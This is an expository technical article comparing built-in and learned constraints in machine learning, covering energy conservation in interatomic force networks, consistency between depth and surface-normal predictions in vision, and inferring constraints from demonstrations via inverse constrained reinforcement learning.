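Bigi and colleagues trained networks on liquid water. PET, a recent design, had an average force error of 19.4 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) with gradient forces and 24.8 with direct ones. Typical forces inside a water molecule are more than a hundred times larger than either error. The direct version had a λ of 0.004, the lowest of the four direct-force models they measured.

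They then simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. With gradient forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With direct forces, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond. At that rate, a one-nanosecond simulation would end thousands of degrees too hot. ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct-force model, heated the water about ten times faster, although its developers had not trained it on this dataset.

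Many simulations use a thermostat, a procedure that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold a target temperature. Bigi and colleagues tried a weak one on PET and on SOAP-BPNN, an older and less accurate design:

| Network | Forces | Force error (meV/Å) | Average temperature (target 300 K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | gradient | 19.4 | 300.3 K |
| PET | direct | 24.8 | 312.8 K |
| SOAP-BPNN | gradient | 41.4 | 300.5 K |
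| SOAP-BPNN | direct | 111.9 | 1.2 million K |

The older network with gradient forces had a much larger force error than PET with direct forces, but it held the right temperature. Choosing between the two by force error would therefore give the wrong model for this job.

Test error can hide the problem. It averages over separate snapshots, so it can't distinguish errors that cancel along a path from errors that add up, as with the ball. Fast vibrations inside molecules also dominate it. In the water data, the forces behind these vibrations are about four times as large as the forces that move whole molecules, so an error in the slow, collective movements hardly affects the average. Bigi and colleagues found that the asymmetry matters most, in relative terms, for these slow movements. Between atoms about 6 Å apart, the asymmetric part of *J* was comparable in size to *J* itself, though both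 were small.

A stronger thermostat brought PET's average temperature to within 0.1 K of the target, but it made molecules move through the water about five times more slowly. The simulation then needs far more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. A gentler thermostat, which controls only the total kinetic energy, also fixed the average, but the oxygen atoms were then about 10 K too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 K too cold. With ORB-v2, the oxygen was 70 K too cold and the hydrogen 36 K too hot. The climate emulator of Chapman and colleagues had a similar problem, where correcting a total hid errors in the parts.

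Bigi and colleagues' solution uses both kinds of force. A single network produces direct forces at every step, and at every eighth step the simulation also calculates gradient forces and corrects for the accumulated difference. The results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a simulation with only gradient forces. The corrected simulation was about 20% slower than one with only direct forces, while the one with only gradient forces was about 90% slower. Correcting only every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable.

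The same combination saves training time. Bigi and colleagues first trained a network on direct forces, then fine-tuned its energy output so that its gradient gave the right forces. The resulting network was as accurate as one trained on gradient forces from the start, and training took about a third of the time.

### Why rotation is easier to learn

Rotating a molecule should leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. Developers can build this rule into a network, making it equivariant, or try to teach it through augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training examples with correspondingly rotated forces. The result is easy to check by rotating an input and comparing the outputs. If the network is slightly off, averaging its predictions over several rotations reduces the error. PET learns the rule through augmentation, and Bigi and colleagues report that such networks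 can be accurate and that the remaining rotational error has negligible or easily controlled effects on the physics.

Augmentation doesn't work for energy conservation. Rotating an input changes the output in a known way, so each training example yields more examples. Conservation relates the forces at neighbouring arrangements of atoms, which altered copies of a single snapshot can't express. Adding λ to the loss would express it, but calculating the full matrix takes one extra evaluation per coordinate, or 576 for a box of 64 water molecules.

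Learning a symmetry can also require extra computation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of many sizes to predict interactions between rigid bodies. Building in the symmetry reduced the amount of data needed, and data augmentation closed this gap if training went on long enough. But the equivariant networks were more accurate at every computing budget they tested.

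Data augmentation may also fall short unless the network averages over the symmetry at prediction time too. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a model that used augmentation only during training missed an accuracy target that the equivariant model reached. It matched the equivariant model when the researchers also averaged each prediction over the transformed inputs. They expected this because their equivariant model imposed its symmetry by averaging the final output, so both models were then doing the same calculation. The result doesn't carry over to networks that build the symmetry into their internal layers.

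Image recognition gives some reason to doubt that learned symmetry holds on unfamiliar data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) tested how consistently vision models respond when an image shifts slightly. Models were less consistent on test images than on training images, and even less consistent on images from a different distribution. But convolutional networks, which were designed with this symmetry in mind, were no more consistent than more flexible networks of the same accuracy, so a design meant to enforce a symmetry doesn't always do so.

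### Current practice with atomic forces

Both approaches remain in use in 2026. In *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) report that direct-force models sometimes have lower benchmark errors than gradient-force models, which is the reverse of the result for water. They suggest that fitting energies and forces separately gives a network more freedom. Dataset size probably matters too, since Bigi and colleagues note that direct-force models become competitive with more data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. They find no evidence that the computation required is a reason to give up exact rotational symmetry, because newer methods have greatly reduced it, though some developers also drop the symmetry to make training easier.

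*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that developers can make directly predicted forces conservative, either by designing the output that way or by adding a constraint. Without either, conservation is not guaranteed, and the review recommends measuring the work done around closed paths and the energy drift in isolated simulations.

Those checks now take less computation. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, test whether *J* is symmetric without calculating all of it. They pick two random directions, nudge all the atoms along one and measure how the force changes along the other, then swap the directions. If the forces are conservative, the two numbers agree. The test needs only a handful of evaluations, however many atoms there are, which weakens Bigi and colleagues' point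 that conservation is hard to monitor. A similar shortcut might make a training penalty practical, but Hänseroth and Dreßler use theirs only for testing.

They ran this and 13 other kinds of test on 64 pretrained models, with scores from 0 to 1. On a test of whether forces match the slope of the energy, the direct-force version of a model called ORB-v3 scored 0.21, the highest in its class. The gradient-force version, which shares most of the same network, scored 0.82. So the direct-force version learned part of the law from training, but followed it much less closely than the version that computes forces by differentiating the energy.

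On the rotation test, models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, while ORB, PET and others that had to learn it scored close to 0. The low scores are probably less serious than they look, because a deviation of half a percent is enough to bring a score below 0.01, and Bigi and colleagues found that small rotation errors do little harm in simulations.

Simulations that use gradient forces can also fail to conserve energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested a network that considers only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one neighbour replaces another in that list, the predicted energy can change abruptly, and a simulation with this network did not conserve energy until the researchers made the neighbour selection change smoothly. Force was the gradient of energy in both versions, but this guarantees conservation in practice only if the energy is smooth enough.

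A network can also obey a physical law exactly and still produce an unstable simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler took a general-purpose model with built-in rotational symmetry and forces computed as energy gradients, and fine-tuned it in three ways on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal. The version with all weights trainable had the lowest force error of the three on held-out data and reproduced the energy barrier they were interested in. It also passed the rotation and conservation tests to machine precision, since fine-tuning can't remove what the architecture enforces. But when they used it to simulate a related sulphur crystal at 300 K, the temperature reached nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original model and the other two fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps.

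## Do learned relations between vision tasks work better than hand-derived geometry?

Researchers often train separate networks to predict how far away things in a photograph are, which way each surface faces and what the objects are. These predictions can contradict one another. *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that finds a ball where a depth network predicts a flat surface. At least one of the networks must be wrong, and training can penalise the contradiction.

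Depth and surface normals are a good pair for comparing written and learned relations, because geometry connects them exactly. A depth map records how far away the visible surface is at each pixel. A normal is an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface, and a normal map has one for each pixel. Anyone who knows the camera's properties can calculate the normals from the depth map:

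1. Turn a pixel and two of its neighbours into points in three-dimensional space.
2. Draw an arrow from the pixel's point to each of the other two. Both arrows lie along the surface.
3. Take the cross product of the arrows, which is perpendicular to both, and scale it to length 1.

The formula is correct, but it magnifies small errors. If two neighbouring points are 5 mm apart and the depth of one is wrong by 1 mm, the calculated surface tilts by 11 degrees. At the edge of a chair, one point may be on the chair and the other on the wall behind it, in which case the calculated surface matches neither.

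Geometry helps much less in the other direction, from normals to distance. A wall 2 metres away and a wall 4 metres away can have identical normals, so no formula can recover the distance from them. A network might still estimate it well, because a normal map of an office shows desks and doors, and the network can learn their usual sizes. Sax (2023), in *Pretrained Representations for Embodied AI*, reports that trained networks were surprisingly good at such conversions.

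Zamir and colleagues therefore learned all the relations from data instead of writing them down, even those with a known formula. They used Taskonomy, a collection of 4 million indoor photographs with several kinds of labels, and trained networks to convert one kind into another. Besides depth and normals, the labels include curvature, edges, object categories and "reshading", which is how the scene would look if the only light were at the camera.

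### From a triangle to a usable loss

Let *x* be a photograph, *y*₁ its true normals and *y*₂ its true depth. One network, *f*₁, predicts normals from the photograph, and another, *f*₂, predicts depth. A third network, *g*, converts normals into depth. Zamir and colleagues start with this loss, where the bars stand for the average absolute difference:

loss = |*f*₁(*x*) − *y*₁| + |*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) − *f*₂(*x*)| + |*f*₂(*x*) − *y*₂|

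The outer terms are ordinary data errors. The three networks form a triangle, and the middle term is the constraint that going from the photograph to normals and then to depth should give the same result as going straight to depth.

Training *f*₁ and *f*₂ together takes a lot of computation, so the next step separates them. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

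|*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ |*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) − *y*₂| + |*f*₂(*x*) − *y*₂|

Replacing the middle term with the right-hand side gives an upper limit on the loss, in which no term contains both *f*₁ and *f*₂. The part that concerns the normals network, now simply *f*, is:

|*f*(*x*) − *y*₁| + |*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *y*₂|

This works if *g* is perfect, but a learned *g* never is. Suppose each map is a single number, with *y*₁ = 10 and *y*₂ = 20. A perfect *g* would double its input, but the learned one doubles it and adds 1. The correct prediction, 10, has a loss of 0 + |21 − 20| = 1. The wrong prediction, 9.5, has a loss of 0.5 + |20 − 20| = 0.5, so training pushes the prediction toward 9.5. The badly learned spring law caused the same kind of false negative.

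Zamir and colleagues remove the problem by applying the triangle inequality again:

|*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *y*₂| ≤ |*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*y*₁)| + |*g*(*y*₁) − *y*₂|

The last term is the error that *g* makes on the true normals. Training *f* can't change it, so they drop it, which leaves the final loss:

loss = |*f*(*x*) − *y*₁| + |*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*y*₁)|

If *f* predicts the true normals, both terms are zero, however bad *g* is. In the example, the loss becomes |*f* − 10| + |(2*f* + 1) − 21|, or 3|*f* − 10|, which is lowest at the correct answer.

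The drawback of this protection is that the true depth *y*₂ no longer appears in the loss. The second term compares the outputs of the same network, *g*, for the predicted and the true normals. It can give some errors in the normals more weight than others, but it can't add new information about the scene. A *g* that always gave the same output would contribute nothing, and a *g* that returned its input unchanged would just double the first term. A useful *g* adds a large penalty for errors in the normals that would cause large errors in the depth map.

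In practice, each network is trained with several such terms, one for each related task. Zamir and colleagues first train the conversion networks, then use them to train the networks that work from photographs. They got the best results by adjusting each term's weight according to the size of its gradient, so the method still needs the balancing that soft constraints usually require.

Sax shows how networks can exploit a less careful version, called cycle consistency. One network turns a photograph into normals, and a second must turn the normals back into the original photograph. This should be impossible, because normals contain no colour or brightness. But the first network added a grid-like pattern to the normals wherever the photograph was dark, which gave the second network the missing information. The final loss does not reward this pattern, because it compares the second network's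 output with what that network produces from the true normals, which have no such pattern. In Sax's tests on Replica, a set of detailed 3D scans of rooms, a network trained with cycle consistency had an average error of 8.4 degrees, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with no constraint.

### The comparison with GeoNet

GeoNet is an earlier method that uses hand-derived relations between depth and normals. Zamir and colleagues reimplemented it and retrained it on Taskonomy, then compared it with their own method and with a network trained without any constraint. They measured each prediction directly, against the true map, and indirectly, after converting it into another kind of map. For example, the indirect error of a normal map "through depth" is the error in the depth inferred from it. Lower numbers are better, and all are multiplied by 100:

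| Prediction and test set | Measured | No constraint | GeoNet | Learned relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, Replica | directly | 4.96 | 4.70 | 4.80 |
| Normals, Replica | through depth | 4.69 | 4.62 | 2.07 |
| Normals, Taskonomy | directly | 5.95 | 5.91 | 6.08 |
| Normals, Taskonomy | through depth | 8.17 | 8.18 | 4.32 |
| Depth, Replica | directly | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.63 |
| Depth, Replica | through normals | 10.47 | 10.47 | 7.01 |
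| Depth, Taskonomy | directly | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| Depth, Taskonomy | through normals | 13.62 | 13.77 | 9.46 |

The direct results for normals are nearly tied. GeoNet is slightly better than the learned relations on both test sets, and on Taskonomy the learned relations are slightly worse than no constraint at all. Sax gives the same comparison in degrees and adds a third test set, NYUv2, where GeoNet does worst, with an error of 10.3 degrees against 9.9 for both learned relations and no constraint. On each of these test sets, the three methods are within about 0.4 degrees of each other.

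The best direct result for the learned relations is on Replica, where their depth error is 11% lower than GeoNet's and 18% lower than the unconstrained network's. But GeoNet relates depth only to normals, while the learned method can relate it to several other tasks, so the advantage may come from having more relations rather than from learning them. On Taskonomy, the three methods' depth errors are almost identical.

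Sax also reports results more favourable to the learned relations, from a comparison with unconstrained networks trained on squared error. The learned relations lowered squared error by 13% for normals, 10% for depth and 19% for reshading. The gap for normals was many times larger than the variation between three repeated runs. In the later tables, however, the squared error for normals on Taskonomy is 1.63 with the learned relations and 1.58 without, so the benefit seems to depend a good deal on how the unconstrained network is trained.

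Learned relations also did not reliably make up for a lack of labels. With 0.25% of the training data, they lowered the direct error for normals on Replica from 7.61 to 7.28 but raised it on Taskonomy from 8.17 to 9.19. Zamir and colleagues conclude that the constraints help when data are scarce, but the results clearly support this only on the indirect measure.

### Does the indirect measure favour the learned method?

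Most of the evidence for learned relations comes from the indirect results, where errors fall by about a third to a half. Zamir and colleagues sensibly measure indirectly because walls, floors and ceilings, which are easy to predict, fill most of an indoor photograph and dominate a direct average. A network could get every chair leg wrong and still score well on that average. Converting normals into curvature, for instance, emphasizes the places where the surface bends.

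The indirect measure may favour the learned method, because training minimises almost the same quantity. Both the measure and the second term of the final loss compare predictions after a network has converted them. If both use the same network *g*, the learned method was trained to score well on the measure, while GeoNet and the unconstrained network were not. Neither the paper nor the supplement reprinted in Sax's thesis identifies the networks that compute the measure.

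Zamir and colleagues also tested a "blind guess", the single normal map that is the best guess on average, whatever the photograph. Its direct error on Taskonomy is 17.77, about three times that of the trained networks. But its error measured through depth is only 7.39, which is better than GeoNet's 8.18 and the unconstrained network's 8.17. The depth measure is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of normals. This is probably because the conversion network learned from true normal maps and handles the small flaws in predicted ones poorly.

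Training on the evaluation measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sax also got an improvement by replacing *g* with an ordinary image-recognition network that had never been trained to convert normals into anything. This lowered the error measured through depth on Replica from 4.69 to 3.45. Measured through reshading, the error was 8.31, lower than with the learned relations (9.99) or GeoNet (12.79). A network with random weights gave no improvement. So comparing normals through a trained network seems to remove flaws that other networks are sensitive to, even when that network was not trained on the relation being tested.

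This could matter to someone who plans to feed predicted normals into another network, but it is weaker evidence that the normals are more accurate. A fairer test for depth would calculate normals from each predicted depth map with the geometric formula, which none of the three methods could have influenced.

### Blurred photographs and unfamiliar places

Zamir and colleagues also tested networks trained on Taskonomy under distribution shift, using blurred photographs, images from the video game Doom, and street scenes from ApolloScape, a driving dataset. Compared with the unconstrained network, the learned relations lowered the error from 53.0 to 46.2 on blurred images, from 64.5 to 54.3 on Doom, and from 59.1 to 55.8 on street scenes. The comparisons did not include GeoNet, so they give no evidence on whether learned relations work better than hand-derived geometry under distribution shift.

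The gains are also small compared with the error that blurring causes. When Zamir and colleagues trained the unconstrained network on 128 blurred images, its error fell from 53.0 to 20.4. The network with learned relations reached 17.4. With only 16 training images from Doom, the errors were 27.1 with learned relations and 35.9 without.

Changing the training data can improve results by a similar amount. Sax trained a normals network on images with artificially altered focus, and its error on blurred images fell from 16.9 to 14.4 degrees. In another experiment, training on five varied datasets instead of Taskonomy alone cut the error on a very different set of photographs from 29.7 to 26.3 degrees. These experiments used other networks and test images, so the improvements can't be compared closely with those from the learned relations, but they suggest that someone who knows which shift to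 expect should try adding suitable data first.

### Disagreement as a warning

Learned relations have a second use that needs no labels. Zamir and colleagues predict normals directly from a photograph, then also predict depth, edges and so on and convert each of those into normals. If the results disagree, something is probably wrong. They call the amount of disagreement Consistency Energy:

energy = average over the other tasks *i* of (|*g*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)| − μᵢ) / σᵢ

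Here *f*(*x*) is the direct prediction, *f*ᵢ predicts task *i* from the photograph, and *g*ᵢ converts that prediction into normals. The numbers μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the disagreement over the dataset. They put all tasks on the same scale, so an energy of 0 means a typical amount of disagreement.

On ordinary Taskonomy test images, the correlation between energy and true error was 0.67. A linear fit on energy would explain about 45% of the variation in error, which is enough to help flag doubtful images but not to replace labels. Energy was much better at detecting unfamiliar images. It reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one 95% of the time. A competing detection method scored 0.51, about the same as chance.

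That was a fairly easy test, since a video game and a street look very different from a photograph of a living room. More encouragingly, when Zamir and colleagues blurred indoor photographs by increasing amounts, energy and error followed a similar pattern. They explain that different routes to the same answer tend to fail in different ways on unfamiliar images.

The warning fails when all the routes make the same error. The networks all learned from the same photographs, and a large mirror, for example, could lead them all to predict a room behind the glass. Energy would then be low because the predictions agree, even though they are wrong. Zamir and colleagues suggest that energy might help a network adapt to new places without labels, but leave this for future work. Directly minimising energy would be risky, since networks could lower it by making the same wrong prediction.

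### Written geometry without labels

The final loss of Zamir and colleagues requires the true normals for each photograph, because its target, *g*(*y*₁), is computed from them. Without labels, the obvious constraint is the middle term of the original triangle, which compares two predictions. With an imperfect *g*, this term would again penalise correct predictions. In the earlier example, predictions of 10 and 20 are both correct, but *g* maps 10 to 21. Zamir and colleagues list training on unlabelled images as an open problem.

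A written formula doesn't have this particular weakness, because nobody fitted it to data. *Taskology* (Lu, Pirk and colleagues, 2020) uses such a formula to train on unlabelled images. One network predicts depth and another predicts normals. Each learns from its own labelled examples, and both also train on a shared set of unlabelled photographs. For those photographs, the method calculates normals from the predicted depth and penalises the angle between them and the second network's predictions.

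They tested this with labelled computer-generated rooms from a dataset called SceneNet and unlabelled photographs of real rooms from another called ScanNet. The results on real rooms were:

| Measure | Separate training | With the geometric constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Normals within 11.25 degrees | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Normals within 22.5 degrees | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Normals within 30 degrees | 46.3% | 46.7% |
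| Relative depth error | 28.2% | 24.9% |

Results improved on both tasks, though most of the predicted surface normals were still far off. The labelled examples are essential because without them, two networks could agree perfectly by predicting a flat wall for every photograph.

Lu and colleagues also wrote constraints for video. One uses predicted depth and motion to reconstruct a frame from a neighbouring one, then compares the result with the recorded frame. It allows only objects such as cars and people to move relative to the background, so predicting depth and motion also requires identifying the pixels that belong to those objects. Training all three tasks together lowered the depth error on street scenes from 0.165 to 0.125 and raised the score for labelling vehicles and pedestrians from 0.455 to 0.478, where 1 is perfect. Because this constraint compares predictions with recorded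 images, it provides evidence about the scene even without labels.

A third constraint assumes that a vehicle keeps its size and hardly changes height between laser scans taken half a second apart. It helped most when labels were scarce, raising the detection score from 17.6 to 23.5 with 5% of the labels but only from 53.0 to 54.2 with all of them. The size assumption is safe, but a car driving up a steep ramp breaks the height assumption, and the constraint would then penalise a correct prediction, as the frictionless law did.

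These experiments compare written constraints with no constraints. They show that written geometry can provide useful training where the final loss of Zamir and colleagues doesn't apply, but they don't show that a learned relation would have done worse on the same unlabelled images. Lu and colleagues mention learning the relations as future work.

### Geometry combined with pretrained models

Researchers still use hand-derived relations between depth and normals in 2026, now sometimes alongside large pretrained models. *GeoSurDepth* (Liu, Wang and Meng, 2026) trains a network to estimate depth from the cameras around a car without using measured depths. It guides the training with Depth Anything V2, a pretrained general-purpose depth model whose depth maps show object shapes clearly but don't give distances in metres.

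Copying those depth maps directly would therefore teach the network the wrong scale. Instead, Liu and colleagues calculate normals from both depth maps with the cross-product formula and penalise differences in direction. If every depth from the pretrained model is too small by the same factor γ, both arrows along the surface are too short by γ, and their cross product is too small by γ². Scaling the normal to length 1 removes this factor, so the normals are the same as if the scale had been right. They average the results from four pairs of neighbours to make the formula less sensitive to individual pixels.

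In this constraint, hand-written geometry specifies how to compute normals from depth, and the pretrained model supplies the target normals. The algebra guarantees that an error scaling all depths by the same factor does no harm, but it can't correct a mistake about a particular object. Liu and colleagues show an example where Depth Anything V2 gets the depth of a truck wrong. The network also learns from ordinary losses that compare images from different cameras and moments, and it doesn't need the pretrained model after training.

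*Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (Sun, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniD, a model that predicts depth, normals and six other properties of a video at once. The researchers adapted a pretrained image generator into eight specialists, one for each property, then trained a single network to reproduce the specialists' internal representations. This network's loss has no term that compares depth with normals, but Sun and colleagues report that its predictions are more consistent with one another than those of existing multi-task models.

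In 2020, Zamir and colleagues found that sharing most of a network between tasks did not make its predictions consistent without an explicit constraint. The pretrained generator or the specialists may explain why Sun and colleagues got a different result, but the two groups also mean different things by consistency. Sun and colleagues' main example is that object outlines line up across the predictions. A depth map and a normal map can show the same outline of a ball but imply different curvature for its surface.

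## Can a constraint be recovered from demonstrations?

The vision networks learned how depth relates to normals from photographs labelled with both, but many constraints have no labelled data. Someone clearing up a kitchen avoids breaking the plates, although nobody wrote that rule down and the person who asked for help may not think to mention it. Developers can often record people doing such a job properly, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from the recordings. The developer supplies the goal as a reward, such as a small penalty for every step. If the person in a recording passed up a way to earn more reward, the method infers that a constraint probably ruled it out.

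Unlike a reward model fitted to people's preferences, a constraint recovered from demonstrations covers only what is off limits, so developers can combine it with a new goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning a reward instead makes training more stable but makes the learned constraint harder to transfer to other environments.

### What a detour reveals

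Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert usually chooses good paths but not always the best one. If a path satisfies the constraint, its probability is:

P(path) = exp(β × reward of the path) / Z

If the path violates the constraint, its probability is zero. Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An expert with a large β almost always takes the best permitted path, and one with β = 0 picks a permitted path at random. Forbidding something the expert never did removes other paths from Z, which makes the expert's own path more probable, especially when the removed paths had high rewards.

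Take a grid with three rows and three columns, where a robot moves up, down, left or right and never enters a cell twice. Each step costs 1 and β is 1, so two extra steps make a path about seven times less likely. In the first task, the robot must get from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right one. The direct path takes two steps, through the bottom-middle cell, but the expert goes up, along the middle row and down again, which takes four. In the second task, from top left to top right, the expert goes straight along the top row. There are 11 possible paths for each task, so the probabilities are easy to calculate:

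| Forbidden cells | First task (detour) | Second task (straight) | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 67% | 6% |
| Bottom middle | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Top middle | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottom middle and top middle | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first task is good evidence that the bottom-middle cell is forbidden, because the expert gave up a shorter path to avoid it. It is weak evidence about the top-middle cell, because every path through that cell takes at least six steps and the expert had little reason to go there. Yet forbidding both cells gives the first recording the highest probability, 100%. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of constraints is allowed, the best-scoring choice is always to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Repeating the task may not help, because an expert who always takes the shortest permitted path produces the same recording every time.

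The second task settles the question because the best path now goes through the top-middle cell. The expert uses that cell, so any constraint that forbids it has a probability of zero. If the expert had gone through the middle row instead, forbidding both cells would have made the two recordings about 15 times as probable as forbidding only the bottom cell.

Scobee and Sastry avoid forbidding too much by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit to the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. In a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, a move that an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make. They also tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but didn't mark all of its cells, and it wrongly marked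 three others. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but probably more false obstacles too.

### Transferring a constraint to another robot

Checking constraints one by one is impractical for a robot whose state consists of more than a hundred numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that scores each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between the policy and the constraint:

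1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores along the expert's trajectories and lower them along the policy's.
4. Repeat with the new constraint.

The two adjustments in step 3 cancel out where the policy and the expert behave alike. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

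One test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earns reward for moving away from its starting point. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, so Anwar and colleagues forbade positions with *x* below −3 and recorded an expert that obeyed this limit. A policy trained with the learned constraint did as well as the expert, and so did a baseline adapted from imitation learning. A simple classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from an unconstrained agent's did much worse.

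They then transferred the constraints to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a different robot that earns reward for moving in a large circle. Only the constraint from their own method let the new robots match an expert. With the two baselines' constraints, the robots never crossed the line, but they earned less than robots trained with no constraint, even though those robots' episodes ended as soon as they crossed it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines' constraints forbade too much. This is probably the same ambiguity as in the grid. A network can distinguish an expert from other agents by rejecting every place the expert didn't go, which matters most when a new task takes the robot to those places.

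The transfer test was fairly easy in one respect, because the true constraint was a threshold on a single coordinate. For the circling robot, the researchers also restricted the network's input to the robot's position.

The method also prevented a simple case of reward hacking. An agent on a rectangular track earned points for driving onto certain tiles, and without a constraint it went back and forth over one tile instead of driving around the track. Recordings of an expert driving full laps were enough to learn a constraint that stopped this.

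### Learning from several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea of the second task systematically. It trains one policy per task, with one constraint shared by all the policies. Training adjusts this constraint to penalise the policies as much as possible relative to the experts. Using several tasks helps because a place that one expert had no reason to visit may be on another expert's route.

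One test used a maze with ten goals, where the robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty, and the method had to infer where the walls were. With demonstrations for only one goal, the network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

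Exact recovery can require far more. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many sufficiently different experts as there are combinations of state and action, or 36 for the nine-cell grid with its four moves, provided that the constraint affects what each expert does. They consider this goal unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee. If the training tasks are drawn at random and there are enough of them, a policy trained on the learned constraint will, on average, be nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from the same source. This does not guarantee safety on an unusual task, which could lead to states that no expert has visited.

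Choosing the tasks deliberately should reduce the number of demonstrations needed, compared with choosing them at random. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) repeatedly picks new starting points and goals for the expert, so that each demonstration reduces the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. A method can also report this uncertainty. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) do so in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by learning a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single constraint.

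### How close learned constraints come

Researchers usually test these methods on constraints they already know, so they can measure the error directly. The table combines results from Kim and colleagues with results from *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024). Overlap is the size of the region that is both truly forbidden and predicted to be forbidden, divided by the size of the region that is either, so a perfect score is 1.

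| True constraint | Source | Recordings | Form given in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 0.75 | Kim and colleagues | 20 | Linear in speed | Error of 0.006 |
| Stay on one side of a line | Kim and colleagues | 20 | Linear in position | Error of 0.000 |
| Speed limits in three directions | Peng and Billard | 30 | None | Overlap of 0.87 |
| Obstacles in 3D space | Peng and Billard | 10 | None | Overlap of 0.46 |

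Knowing the form of the constraint seems to help a great deal, as it did in the search for the pendulum's energy, though the tests also differ in other ways. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the experts' actions, their method no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the resulting policies were as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

The 3D result is better for safety than its overlap of 0.46 suggests. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden space, and the policy entered that space in fewer than 1% of its steps. But more than half of what the constraint forbade was safe. Nearly all the errors were safe regions marked as forbidden, which are false negatives in the terms used for training signals.

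Peng and Billard's method assumes that everything the expert did is safe. It treats states on trajectories that earn more reward than the expert's as forbidden, but only if they are far enough from every recorded state. A person sets that distance. If it were zero, the method would forbid nearly everything the expert didn't visit, so a person still has to decide how to treat states that aren't in the recordings.

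In the test with three speed limits, Peng and Billard's policy broke the limits 3.5% of the time, compared with 28% for a policy trained with Anwar and colleagues' method. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) also found Anwar and colleagues' method weak on constraints more complicated than a single threshold. On four small test problems, its mean squared error was between 0.11 and 0.27, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for Gaurav and colleagues' method. If the true values are all 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 everywhere would give an error of 0.25. Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods, and Gaurav and colleagues say that Anwar and colleagues' method may need more careful tuning.

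Their own method learns rules that hold on average, such as using no more than 3 units of energy per attempt. They call these constraints soft, a term that here describes the rule rather than the penalty that enforces it. Such rules allow experts to exceed the limit occasionally, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single violation in the recordings gives the correct constraint a probability of zero.

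All these methods also depend on the developer knowing what the expert was trying to do. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if an expert performs poorly, their method would infer false constraints that make the poor performance look optimal. If a driver takes the long way home out of habit, for example, the method could infer that the shorter road is forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) relaxes part of the assumption that the developer knows the expert's goal. It infers individual preferences along with a shared constraint from demonstrations by experts who pursue different goals.

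### When the constraint depends on the expert's abilities

Even perfect recordings may not reveal the original rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers an expert driver who must not hit a tree. The driver also avoids every situation where a crash is inevitable, so recordings of safe driving are consistent with both "never hit the tree" and "never get into a position where you will hit the tree". The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the method learns the second rule, which depends on the vehicle.

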